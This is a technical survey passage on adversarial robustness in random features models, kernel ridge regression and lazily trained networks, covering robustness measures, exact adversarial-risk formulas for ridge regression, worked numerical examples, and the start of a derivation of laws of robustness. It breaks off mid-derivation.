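# Robustness Tradeoffs in Random Features Models and Kernel Ridge Regression

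## The models, the limits and the ways of measuring robustness

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, called adversarial perturbations, can cause large errors in a machine-learning model that does well on ordinary data. The less harm these perturbations do, the more robust the model is. In a deep network, the worst perturbation is hard to find and even harder to predict from theory, partly because theory poorly describes the optimization that produces the trained weights. A few simpler models avoid much of this difficulty. In random features models, kernel ridge regression and networks under "lazy" training, the output depends linearly on the trained parameters. Least-squares training then has an explicit solution, so theorists can differentiate the trained model's output with respect to the input to see how sharply it changes. Much of what they can prove about how width, label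 noise and regularization affect robustness comes from these models.

### Noisy labels and random features

The task is supervised regression. A learner receives n training pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a vector of d numbers and the label is

y_i = g(x_i) + ξ_i.

Here g is the target function and ξ_i is label noise, independent of the input, with mean zero and variance τ². No predictor can have an expected squared error below τ² on fresh noisy labels. A training error well below τ² therefore means that the model has fitted some of the noise. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) accordingly defines memorization as a training error of at most a fixed fraction, such as half, of the best achievable test error. Interpolation, an exact fit to every label, is the extreme case. Many calculations use the simplest target, g(x) = β·x with a weight vector β of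 length 1. For instance, *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) combines it with standard Gaussian inputs.

A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values:

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to N.

The number N is the width, and σ is a nonlinear activation function such as the ReLU, max(0, t). The learner draws the vectors w_j at random, independently of the data, and trains only the output weights θ_j. The width can be varied without changing the input dimension d. In ordinary linear regression, the number of parameters equals d, so it is poorly suited to studying the effect of adding parameters.

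The random features model was introduced to speed up kernel methods, which compare each new input with the training inputs through a similarity function K(x, x′) and become slow when n is large. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced K with an inner product of random features, which are sines and cosines of random projections of the input. Each random frequency gives an unbiased estimate of K(x, x′), and averaging over many frequencies reduces the error. For any one pair of inputs and D frequencies, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), so with 1,000 frequencies the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is under 1.4 percent. On a census regression task with 18,000 examples, ridge regression on 500 frequencies took 36 seconds and reached 5 percent error, compared with 13 minutes and 9 percent for an exact kernel machine.

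### From random features to a kernel

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric similarity function whose matrix of values on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Each kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖ on that space, which is large for functions that the kernel treats as complicated. Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimizes

Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²,

where λ is the ridge penalty. The minimizer has a closed form. Write K(X, X) for the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs, K(x, X) for the row of similarities between a new input x and the training inputs, and y for the vector of labels. Then

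f(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y.

Ridge regression on random features leads to the same expression. Suppose the learner minimizes the squared training error plus λN Σ_j θ_j². Solving for θ and substituting it back gives a prediction that depends on the features only through their averaged products,

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_j σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′),

and the prediction is exactly the kernel formula with K_N in place of K. A random features model is thus kernel ridge regression with a random kernel. As N grows, the law of large numbers drives K_N to its expectation K over the random weights, and the fitted function converges to the kernel predictor.

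At finite width the random kernel behaves, on average, like the limiting kernel with a larger penalty. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, proved this for features drawn from a Gaussian process. Let d_1, …, d_n be the eigenvalues of K(X, X). The effective penalty λ̃ solves

λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/N) Σ_i d_i/(λ̃ + d_i).

The sum, denoted D, is a standard count of the degrees of freedom that the fit uses. The equation rearranges to λ̃ = λ/(1 − D/N), so when D is half of N, the model acts as if its penalty were twice the nominal one. But this describes the average over draws of the features. Individual draws scatter around that average, and without a penalty the scatter becomes very large when N = n.

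Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, showed how wide a random features model must be to match the test error of the infinitely wide kernel in high dimension. If the width N is somewhat larger than the sample size n, with N ≥ n^(1+δ) for some δ > 0, the two have the same test error, and more width changes almost nothing. If N ≤ n^(1−δ), the random features model does worse. These results require conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions that hold, for example, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The theorem concerns ordinary test error, so it doesn't guarantee that the slopes of the two predictors also agree.

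Setting the penalty to zero, or letting it shrink to zero, yields the minimum-norm interpolator

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

provided the kernel matrix is invertible. It passes through every label, noise included, and among all functions in the kernel's space that do so it has the smallest norm. Gradient descent finds it without being told to. As Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, recall, gradient descent on a linear-in-parameters model converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point, and from a start at zero the closest fit is the smallest one. From any other start the initial function leaves a trace in the final one, which is why so many theorems assume a zero output at initialization.

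### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

A random features model never trains its first layer. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) brings the other weights back in, at the price of an approximation. Let f(x; θ) be a network with all its weights collected in θ, and θ_0 their random initial values. If training changes the weights by a small amount a, then

f(x; θ_0 + a) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + a·∇_θ f(x; θ_0).

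The right-hand side is linear in a, with the gradient ∇_θ f(x; θ_0) as its vector of features. The inner product of these features at x and x′ is the NTK. For a two-layer network with output weights v_j, the features that belong to the first layer are v_j σ′(w_j·x) x, one block of d numbers for each neuron. An NTK model of width N that trains this layer therefore has Nd parameters, where a random features model of the same width has N. (The gradient here is with respect to the weights. Robustness depends on the gradient with respect to the input, ∇f(x), which is a different object.)

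Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They showed that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network with a smooth activation become infinitely wide, the NTK converges to a kernel that does not depend on the random initialization and stays constant during training. Training by gradient descent then amounts to descent in the function space of that kernel, which is a convex problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this theory as one of the most successful tools for analyzing how networks train and generalize, and lists several lines of work that use the kernel as a stand-in for a sufficiently wide network.

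Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime lazy training and traced it to the scale of the model rather than its width. If the output of almost any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the labels, and over such a short distance the model is nearly linear in the weights. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs of the true and linearized models differ by the same order. Large width often leads to lazy training because the usual choice of initial weights contains such a scaling.

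The same paper also gives the main reason for caution. When standard convolutional networks for image recognition were pushed into the lazy regime, their performance fell to a level no better than that of some classical linear methods. According to the paper, lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep networks on hard problems. A theorem about an NTK model holds for lazily trained networks, and experiments are needed to show how far it applies to networks trained in the usual way.

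### The proportional limit and double descent

Exact formulas for these models usually require n, d and N to be large, and they depend on how the three grow relative to one another. In the proportional limit, all three go to infinity while N/d and n/d approach constants. Random matrix theory then replaces the random training set and random features with a few deterministic equations, and the predicted curves match simulations with d as small as 100.

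The limit also restricts what a model can learn. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) recount in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* that learning a degree-m polynomial component of the target requires on the order of d^m samples when the kernel depends on the inner product x·x′ and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. With n proportional to d, the model can then learn only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts like additional label noise.

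Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error of random features ridge regression in this limit, for inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d. With a vanishing penalty, the error shows double descent as the width N increases. It falls, then rises and diverges at the interpolation threshold N = n, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every label. Beyond the threshold, it keeps falling as the width grows. For a linear target and a high enough signal-to-noise ratio, an extremely wide model with almost no penalty has the lowest test error.

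In linear regression, the peak comes entirely from the variance, the part of the error due to label noise. In the random features model the bias diverges too, so the peak appears even with noiseless labels. In one of Mei and Montanari's plots, with n/d = 3 and τ = 0, the predicted and simulated errors both spike at N/d = 3. Past the peak, both bias and variance decrease strictly with width. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak, so that the error falls steadily as parameters are added. A very wide model does best with a vanishing penalty when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value, and with a positive penalty when it is below. Mei and Montanari explain the vanishing penalty by the nonlinear part of the activation, which adds roughly a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and so already acts as a ridge penalty.

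Mei and Montanari take d to infinity first and then the penalty to zero. They conjecture that the exact interpolator has the same error. Their "infinitely wide" model has a width N that grows faster than d, which is a weaker condition than N = ∞ at fixed d, and the model still learns only linear functions.

Test error doesn't measure how a model responds to perturbed inputs, because it compares the values of the predictor and the target function but ignores their slopes. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 that oscillates a thousand times per unit of distance to a perfect predictor raises the squared test error by about 0.00005, but makes the slope swing by thousands of times the ripple's height. An interpolating model may contain similar ripples, since it has to bend towards each noisy label and back again. The wide interpolators with the lowest test error could therefore still be fragile, and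 their robustness has to be calculated separately.

### Four measures and how they are related

The most direct measure is adversarial risk. With squared loss and an attacker who can move the input by any vector Δ of length at most ε,

AR(f) = E max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ ε} (y − f(x + Δ))².

Adversarial risk keeps the label y fixed while the input is perturbed, so a correct function can have a high adversarial risk. For a noiseless linear target with ‖β‖ = 1 and standard Gaussian inputs, the target function has adversarial risk ε² and the zero function has risk 1. The zero function therefore has the lower adversarial risk whenever the perturbation radius ε is above 1.

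The other three measures use the gradient ∇f(x) of the model with respect to its input. For a small perturbation, f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ. The attacker does best by spending the whole radius along the gradient, in whichever direction makes the existing error r = y − f(x) larger. The worst error is then about |r| + ε‖∇f(x)‖, and squaring and averaging gives

AR(f) ≈ E r² + 2ε E(|r|·‖∇f(x)‖) + ε² E‖∇f(x)‖².

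The first term is the ordinary test error on noisy labels. The last contains the mean squared gradient length, also known as the Dirichlet energy, whose square root S is the Sobolev seminorm. The middle term lies between zero and 2εS√(E r²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To first order, then,

E r² + ε²S² ≤ AR(f) ≤ (√(E r²) + εS)²,

and the upper bound is at most twice the lower one. Test error and Sobolev seminorm together fix the adversarial risk to within a factor of two, as long as the linear approximation holds over the whole radius.

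For a linear model, the worst error always equals |r| + ε‖∇f(x)‖. Hassani and Javanmard proved that, for a random features model with a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, the same formula holds up to a term that vanishes as d grows in the proportional limit, even though ε stays fixed. Their result assumes that the output weights have bounded total size and that no single weight is too large. The formula holds in this case because a ReLU bends only at zero, and a perturbation of fixed length pushes few of the N neurons across that point. It can fail for other functions, which may be flat at x but steep a short distance away.

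The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) closes this gap. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so an attack of radius ε can never move the output by more than ε·Lip(f). That makes a small Lipschitz constant a guarantee. A large one proves little, as Dohmatob points out, because a function may be steep only in a tiny region that the data almost never visit and constant everywhere else. The Sobolev seminorm averages over the data and is never larger than Lip(f), so a lower bound on the seminorm is the stronger statement. Theorems known as laws of robustness give lower bounds of both kinds for models that fit noise. (Dohmatob's inputs lie on a sphere, and the definition drops the part of the gradient that points off the sphere. For a linear function this removes on average a fraction 1/d of the squared length.)

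The fourth measure, sensitivity, is the input's length times the gradient's length, ‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖. Bombari and colleagues derive it by letting the attacker change the input by up to a fixed fraction δ of its length, whatever the dimension. To first order, the output then changes by at most δ times the sensitivity. When outputs are of order one, they call a model robust if its sensitivity at a typical test input stays bounded as the problem grows, and fragile if that sensitivity grows without limit.

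All four measures assume an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation. Some papers instead average over random perturbations, which is a much weaker test. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√d along the gradient, so a chosen perturbation can change the function's output as much as random noise about √d times larger.

### Converting between input scalings

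The last source of confusion is input length. Hassani and Javanmard use Gaussian inputs, whose length is close to √d, and an attack of fixed radius ε. Bombari and colleagues also use inputs of length √d, but their attack radius is a fixed fraction δ of that length. Dohmatob uses inputs of length 1 and reports the gradient itself. Dividing every input by √d without changing the predictions multiplies the gradient by √d and divides every attack radius by √d, but does not change the sensitivity.

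| Quantity | Inputs of length √d | Same data rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of an attack set at ε for length √d | ε | ε/√d |
| That attack as a fraction of the input | ε/√d | ε/√d |
| Radius of an attack set at a fraction δ | δ√d | δ |
| Gradient length of a given function | G | G√d |
| Sensitivity of that function | G√d | G√d |
| Gradient length of β·x with ‖β‖ = 1 at length √d | 1 | √d |
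| Sensitivity of that linear target | √d | √d |
| Its output change under the radius-ε attack | ε | ε |
| Its output change under the fraction-δ attack | δ√d | δ√d |

Whether the linear target counts as robust depends on the criterion. Its gradient has length 1 whatever the dimension d, so an attack of fixed radius changes its output by a bounded amount, and it counts as robust. But its sensitivity is √d, so it is not robust by the fixed-fraction criterion, and it becomes less robust as d grows. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784 and √d is 28. An attack of radius 1 is then less than 4 percent of the input's length and moves the output by 1, which is one standard deviation of the target. An attack of 10 percent of the input's length has radius 2.8 and moves the output by 2.8.

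The phrase "unit weights" can also mislead. Dohmatob's example target is also linear with weights of length at most 1, but its inputs have length 1. The target's sensitivity is at most 1 and its values have a variance of at most 1/d, while the label noise has constant size. In high dimension the labels are almost pure noise, so this learning problem is much harder than Hassani and Javanmard's, even though the formula looks the same.

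Neither criterion suits all data. Bombari and colleagues argue for the fixed fraction because changing every pixel of an image by a given amount produces a perturbation whose length grows like √d. This is a fair description of images, but it fits poorly with the evenly spread inputs that most of the theorems assume. For Gaussian inputs, the mean squared gradient length of a function is at least its variance, by the Poincaré inequality. Any function whose values vary by order one across the data therefore has a typical (root mean square) gradient length of at least order one, and a sensitivity of at least order √d. On such data, a model can have bounded sensitivity across the distribution only if it is nearly constant. Hassani and Javanmard cite the corresponding fact for classification, that on the unit sphere, perturbations much longer than 1/√d drive the robust error of every model towards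 one. Real images do not fill the sphere evenly, so the objection may well be weaker for them.

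## Calculating adversarial risk exactly for ridge regression

The worst-case error of a linear predictor f(x) = θ·x under an attack of radius ε is |r| + ε‖θ‖, where r is the error on the clean input. With Gaussian data, the mean square of this worst-case error has a closed form. In the proportional limit, kernel ridge regression with a smooth kernel behaves like a linear model, so the same formula applies.

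### The risk of a linear predictor

Suppose the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so that their length is close to √d. The labels are y = β·x + ξ, with ‖β‖ = 1 and Gaussian noise of variance τ². The clean error is then

r = (β − θ)·x + ξ,

which is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

s² = τ² + ‖θ − β‖².

This s² is the ordinary squared test error, noise included. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation s has mean absolute value s√(2/π), so averaging (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² gives

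AR(θ) = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) proved this formula in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* and used it to find the best possible trade-off between clean and adversarial risk. For a given length ‖θ‖, the clean error is smallest when θ points along β, so the best predictor is always a shrunken copy cβ of the true weights, even with unlimited data. For τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the best c is about 0.64. It falls to zero once ε reaches √(π/2)/√(1 + τ²), here about 1.02, and beyond that no linear predictor beats a constant prediction of zero. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) describes the same fall to zero for Gaussian inputs with a general covariance.

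If the inputs have covariance Σ, the clean error in the formula becomes τ² + (θ − β)·Σ(θ − β). *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) covers this case for attacks measured in any norm. Changing the attacker's norm replaces ‖θ‖ with the dual norm. For example, if the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the Euclidean length.

### What the ridge penalty trades

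Ridge regression chooses θ to minimize

Σ_i (y_i − θ·x_i)² + nλ‖θ‖²,

where λ is the penalty per training example. In the proportional limit, with d/n → γ, both s and ‖θ‖ settle to fixed values. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, give these limits through the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool of random matrix theory. For isotropic inputs (equal variance in every direction) they reduce to a few lines of algebra. Let

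D = √((γ − 1 − λ)² + 4γλ) and q = (γ − 1 − λ + D)/(2γ).

The fitted weights recover a fraction 1 − q of the signal, meaning that θ·β = 1 − q. The squared distance ‖θ − β‖² has a part B due to missing signal and a part V due to label noise:

B = (λ + (γ − 1)q)/D and V = γτ²(q − B)/λ.

Then s² = τ² + B + V, and expanding ‖θ − β‖² gives ‖θ‖² = B + V + 1 − 2q. These are all the quantities the risk formula needs.

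As λ goes to zero with γ > 1, the fit becomes the minimum-norm interpolator, with B = 1 − 1/γ, V = τ²/(γ − 1) and ‖θ‖² = 1/γ + τ²/(γ − 1). Both V and ‖θ‖ diverge at the interpolation threshold, γ = 1, and fall as γ grows. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that with more coordinates available, the interpolator can spread the same fit over more of them, which takes a smaller norm. B rises with γ because n examples reveal a shrinking share of a d-dimensional weight vector.

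Hastie and colleagues also show that, for isotropic inputs and noisy labels, a tuned positive penalty always gives a lower clean error than interpolation. The best value is λ = γτ² for a unit signal. An attack raises it further. At the clean optimum a slight increase in λ leaves s unchanged to first order, but still reduces ‖θ‖, so the adversarial risk must fall. A penalty tuned on clean data, by cross-validation say, is therefore always somewhat too weak for a model that will face attacks. This argument needs the clean optimum to exist at a finite λ, which it does here. (The advantage of a positive penalty in clean error is less general: when β lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, Hastie and colleagues find cases where the best penalty vanishes.)

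### Why a kernel behaves like a ridge penalty

Now rescale the inputs to unit length, z = x/√d, and take a kernel that depends only on the inner product, K(z, z′) = φ(z·z′), with φ smooth. In high dimension two independent inputs are almost orthogonal. Their inner product is of order 1/√d, whereas the inner product of an input with itself is 1. Off the diagonal of the kernel matrix, a first-order Taylor expansion around zero is therefore accurate:

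φ(z_i·z_j) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0) z_i·z_j.

On the diagonal the same expression would give φ(0) + φ′(0), but the actual entry is φ(1). Writing Z for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, 1 for a column of ones and I for the identity matrix, we get

K(Z, Z) ≈ φ(0) 11ᵀ + φ′(0) ZZᵀ + (φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0)) I.

*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) proved that the largest singular value of the difference tends to zero in the proportional limit, after a small correction to the constant term. The correction is needed because there are n² neglected second-order terms, which matter together even though each is tiny. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear transformations of vectors whose coordinates are independent and have slightly more than four finite moments. It also requires φ to have three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near 1.

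A new test input is nearly orthogonal to every training input, so its row of similarities contains the constant and the linear part but nothing like the diagonal term. Inserting both approximations into the kernel formula gives

f(z) ≈ zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + κI)⁻¹y, with κ = (φ(1) − φ(0) − φ′(0))/φ′(0).

The constant φ(0) only adds an intercept, which has no effect in the limit when the labels average zero. The rest is linear ridge regression with penalty κ, even though the kernel method had no penalty. An explicit kernel penalty would increase κ by that penalty divided by φ′(0). Rescaling the inputs back to length √d and expressing the penalty per example gives λ = κd/n.

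Because of the diagonal term, the kernel predictor can pass through every noisy label and still resemble a ridge fit that misses them. The kernel adds a bump around each training input to make up the difference between the ridge prediction and the label. In high dimension, a fresh input almost never comes close enough to a training input for the bump to affect its prediction.

Robustness also depends on the predictor's gradient, which El Karoui's theorem doesn't cover, but the same expansion can be used to approximate it. The kernel predictor is a weighted sum Σ_i c_i φ(z·z_i), and its gradient is Σ_i c_i φ′(z·z_i) z_i. At a typical test input every z·z_i is close to zero, so each φ′(z·z_i) is close to φ′(0) and the gradient is close to that of the linear model. An attack of fixed radius ε on inputs of length √d has radius ε/√d once the inputs are rescaled to unit length. It changes each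 inner product by at most ε/√d, which is too little to move a typical test input into the bumps around the training points.

For the infinite-width random features model with a ReLU and standard Gaussian first-layer weights, the kernel on unit-length inputs is

φ(t) = [√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)]/(2π).

This gives φ(1) = 1/2, φ(0) = 1/(2π) and φ′(0) = 1/4, and hence κ = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. The more strongly curved kernel exp(2t) has κ ≈ 2.19, and a linear kernel has κ = 0. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) identified this curvature term as the reason interpolating kernels can predict well, and derived an upper bound on their test error in which the term acts as a ridge penalty. They also ran kernel ridge regression on pairs of MNIST handwritten digits with nine explicit penalties from 0 to 1.28. A penalty of zero gave the lowest test error for virtually all pairs. This suggests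 that the curvature term can provide enough regularization on real images, at least for clean inputs.

The reduction relies on near-orthogonality, and El Karoui warns that real data may not have this property. The calculations of Wortsman and Loureiro show that it fails if the variances of the input coordinates fall like j^(−α) with α > 1. A few coordinates then dominate however large d is, and inner products between inputs don't shrink. The reduction also fails in a fixed dimension, where the kernel stays nonlinear as the sample grows. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) studies sample sizes that grow like a power of d, for which the linear term no longer fully describes the kernel.

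### A worked example

As an example, suppose d/n = 2, the signal has unit norm, the noise variance is τ² = 0.5, and the attack radius is ε = 0.5 on inputs of length √d. For a 784-pixel image, this radius is about 1.8 percent of the input's length. The ReLU kernel corresponds to λ = 0.363 × 2 ≈ 0.73. The formulas give q ≈ 0.675, B ≈ 0.578 and V ≈ 0.134, so s² ≈ 1.21 and ‖θ‖² ≈ 0.362. The attacked error is 1.21 + 0.53 + 0.09 ≈ 1.83, and the middle term accounts for most of the increase caused by the attack.

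| Predictor | Effective λ | Clean error | Length of θ | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolator | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| ReLU kernel interpolator | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| Ridge regression tuned on clean data | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| exp(2t) kernel interpolator | 4.39 | 1.29 | 0.27 | 1.55 |
| Zero predictor | infinite | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| True weights β | none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
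| Shrunken weights 0.64β | none | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.14 |

The ReLU kernel interpolator fits every noisy label, yet its clean error is within 0.005 of the lowest that any ridge penalty can reach. It is also much more robust than the linear interpolator, but it beats predicting zero everywhere only when the attack radius is below about 0.25.

No ridge penalty does much better. The lowest attacked error on the ridge path is 1.4998, at a penalty of about 125, where the weights are nearly zero. The cause is limited data, since the true weights, when shrunk, reach an error of 1.14 under the same attack. With half as many examples as dimensions, much of the fitted θ is unrelated to the target. The linear interpolator has a component of length 0.50 along β and one of length 0.87 perpendicular to it. Shrinking θ as a whole cannot remove the perpendicular component without also removing the useful one.

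These values also depend on the convention that the label stays fixed while the input moves, so even the true weights' risk rises from 0.50 to 1.31 under attack. But an attacker restricted to directions orthogonal to β, who can't change the true function's value, does nearly as much harm to the fitted linear interpolator (2.53) and ReLU kernel (1.72).

### Interpolation can hurt without label noise

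Noise causes part of the interpolator's excess length in this example, but Donhauser and colleagues show that interpolation can be harmful even when the labels are exact. They assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, noiseless linear labels and the proportional limit, and they allow only attacks orthogonal to β. The true function has zero error under such attacks, so any harm must come from the fitted model.

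The risk formula has the same form, with the length of θ's component orthogonal to β replacing ‖θ‖. A ridge penalty increases the error along β, because it shrinks the recovered signal, and decreases the orthogonal component. Without noise, a penalty of zero minimizes the clean error. Increasing the penalty slightly from zero leaves the clean error unchanged to first order, as at the optimum in the noisy case, but still reduces the orthogonal component. So for any ε > 0, some positive penalty makes the linear interpolator more robust.

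The size of the effect varies with d/n. Donhauser and colleagues use an attack radius of ε = 0.4 in their plots. At that radius and d/n = 2, the attacked error is 0.766 for the interpolator and 0.746 at λ = 0.2, a small difference. At d/n = 8, the interpolator's clean error is 0.875, but its attacked error is 1.09, above the zero predictor's 1.00. The ideal penalty also grows with d/n. Simulations with 1,000 examples closely match the predicted curves.

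The effective penalty matters here, rather than the exact fit itself. At d/n = 2, the ReLU kernel interpolator has an effective penalty of 0.73, well above the best value for this noiseless problem, and its attacked error is 0.767, no better than the linear interpolator's. Adding an explicit penalty to the kernel's own would only increase this error.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification. In logistic regression trained against attacks with a bounded change to each coordinate, a positive ridge penalty gave lower robust error than the limit as the penalty goes to zero, even with noiseless labels. In one experiment, flipping some training labels made unregularized classifiers more robust, because the noisy data ruled out the fragile maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, and they don't recommend label noise as a defence. For shallow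 neural networks trained on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3, with ambiguous examples removed, stopping early gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence. Their proofs don't cover these networks because they require an explicit formula for the attack.

### Vanishing clean error with diverging adversarial risk

In the isotropic examples, adversarial risk is higher than clean risk but stays finite away from γ = 1. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study "benign overfitting" for inputs whose variance is very uneven. In this regime, a model interpolates noisy labels and its clean error still approaches the best possible value as n grows. Hao and Zhang prove that, for the minimum-norm linear interpolator, the excess clean risk tends to zero while the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed attack radius.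 Both risks compare the prediction with the noiseless target, so they exclude label noise at test time.

The theorem needs a few strong input directions that carry nearly all the signal, and a long tail of weak directions. Suppose the tail has total variance T. The tail parts of different training inputs are almost orthogonal, each with squared length near T. To absorb a noise value ξ_i, the interpolator adds the i-th tail vector multiplied by ξ_i/T. Over n examples this contributes

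nτ²/T

to ‖θ‖². A fresh input has a tail almost orthogonal to all of these vectors, so the added weights hardly affect its prediction. An attacker, however, can move the input directly along them.

As an example of how large the gap can be, let one direction have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, and let n² further directions have variance 1/n² each, so that T = 1 and inputs have length near √2. With n = 10,000 and τ² = 0.5, the excess clean error is only about 0.0001. But ‖θ‖² is about 5,000, so θ has length about 71, and an attack of radius 0.1 can move the output by about seven times the standard deviation of the target. With the true weights, which have length 1, the same attack would move the output by at most 0.1.

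Besides the benign-overfitting condition, the theorem assumes sub-Gaussian inputs (with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's) built from independent components, a true weight vector of finite length with randomly signed coordinates, and noise whose variance is much larger than T/n. The noise is essential because without it, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights and can't be longer than they are, so Hao and Zhang call it robust. This is consistent with Donhauser and colleagues' results, since a ridge penalty may still lower a noiseless interpolator's adversarial risk even though that risk stays bounded.

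Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the excess clean risk larger than the interpolator's by a factor that grows without limit. The excess clean risk may still go to zero, but more slowly. The conditions require that the input variances and the signal decay slowly across directions and that the noise not be too large. The construction above violates them, and there a penalty of λ = 1/√n = 0.01 cuts the length of θ from 71 to about 1.2 while raising the excess clean error only from about 0.0001 to 0.00015. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when the variances or the signal decay fast, a model that keeps only the leading directions can be both accurate and robust, but they reply that in practice one seldom knows where to set the cutoff.

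They extend the divergence result to a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime. The network's width must grow faster than the square of the input dimension, the dimension must grow faster than the sample size, and the linearized network must be able to represent the true function with weights a bounded distance from their initial values. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that these assumptions about the true function are so stringent that they in effect reduce the NTK to a linear model. The objection seems fair, since kernels readily lose their nonlinear part when inputs are high-dimensional. The extension shows that lazy networks can have the same problem as linear models, but it doesn't show what effect their nonlinearity would have. Hou and colleagues instead keep the input dimension fixed.

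### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

A linear classifier's robustness depends only on the direction of θ, not its length. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any predicted sign, so shrinkage alone can't make the classifier more robust.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out when an attacker can flip the prediction of a linear classifier without changing the true score β·x. Such an attack must be orthogonal to β. With a Euclidean budget ε, it can succeed if and only if ε times the length of θ's orthogonal component is at least |θ·x|, the score that the attack has to overcome. For isotropic Gaussian inputs of length about √d, the probability that a successful attack exists is

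2Φ(ε√(1 − m²)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and m is the cosine of the angle between θ and β.

The signs of the fitted models from the worked example can be used as classifiers. The linear interpolator has m = 0.50 and the ReLU kernel interpolator has m = 0.54. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can flip 33.5 percent of the linear interpolator's predictions and 32.6 percent of the kernel interpolator's. These shares are close, although the models' attacked squared errors in regression were 2.73 and 1.83. The attack budget ε matters much more than the choice between these two models. For 784-dimensional inputs, an attack of 10 percent of the input's length gives ε = 2.8, and the share for the linear interpolator rises to 98 percent. When the attack is a fixed fraction of the input's length, this share tends to one as d grows, unless θ and β are perfectly aligned.

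The condition is stricter than preserving the label, since many perturbations change the true score without changing its sign. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their error measure as a lower bound on the harm from label-preserving attacks and the usual robust error as an upper bound. When the true labels are noiseless and the attacks are Euclidean, restricting the attacker to directions orthogonal to β has the same effect on the error as multiplying the radius by √(1 − m²). For the linear interpolator above, this reduces the radius by only 13 percent. A poorly aligned classifier is thus nearly as exposed to attacks that preserve the true score as to unrestricted ones.

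They also count separately the inputs that the model classifies correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it. This changes the conclusion about overparameterization, because in their model with hidden low-dimensional structure and adversarial training, more parameters can lower the overall robust error while making correctly classified inputs easier to flip. The trends for label-preserving attacks can also reverse when the number of parameters is extremely large.

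## Fitting noisy labels forces steep functions

In linear regression with isotropic inputs, fitting the label noise exactly adds τ²n/(d − n) to the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator's weights. Laws of robustness extend this link between noise and steepness to nonlinear models. They show that a model with a limited number of parameters must be steep somewhere if its training error on noisy labels is below the noise level, whichever algorithm trained it. Most of these theorems assume inputs of length about 1, so the slopes and Lipschitz constants below refer to that scale unless stated otherwise.

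### From low training error to steep slopes

The general argument comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It starts by substituting y_i = g(x_i) + ξ_i into the training error and expanding the square:

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² = (1/n) Σ_i ξ_i² + (2/n) Σ_i ξ_i g(x_i) − (2/n) Σ_i ξ_i f(x_i) + (1/n) Σ_i (g(x_i) − f(x_i))².

With many examples, the first term on the right is close to the noise variance τ². The second is close to zero, because the noise averages zero at every input, and the last can't be negative. If the training error is at most τ² − η for some margin η > 0, only the third term can have brought it down that far. This requires, approximately,

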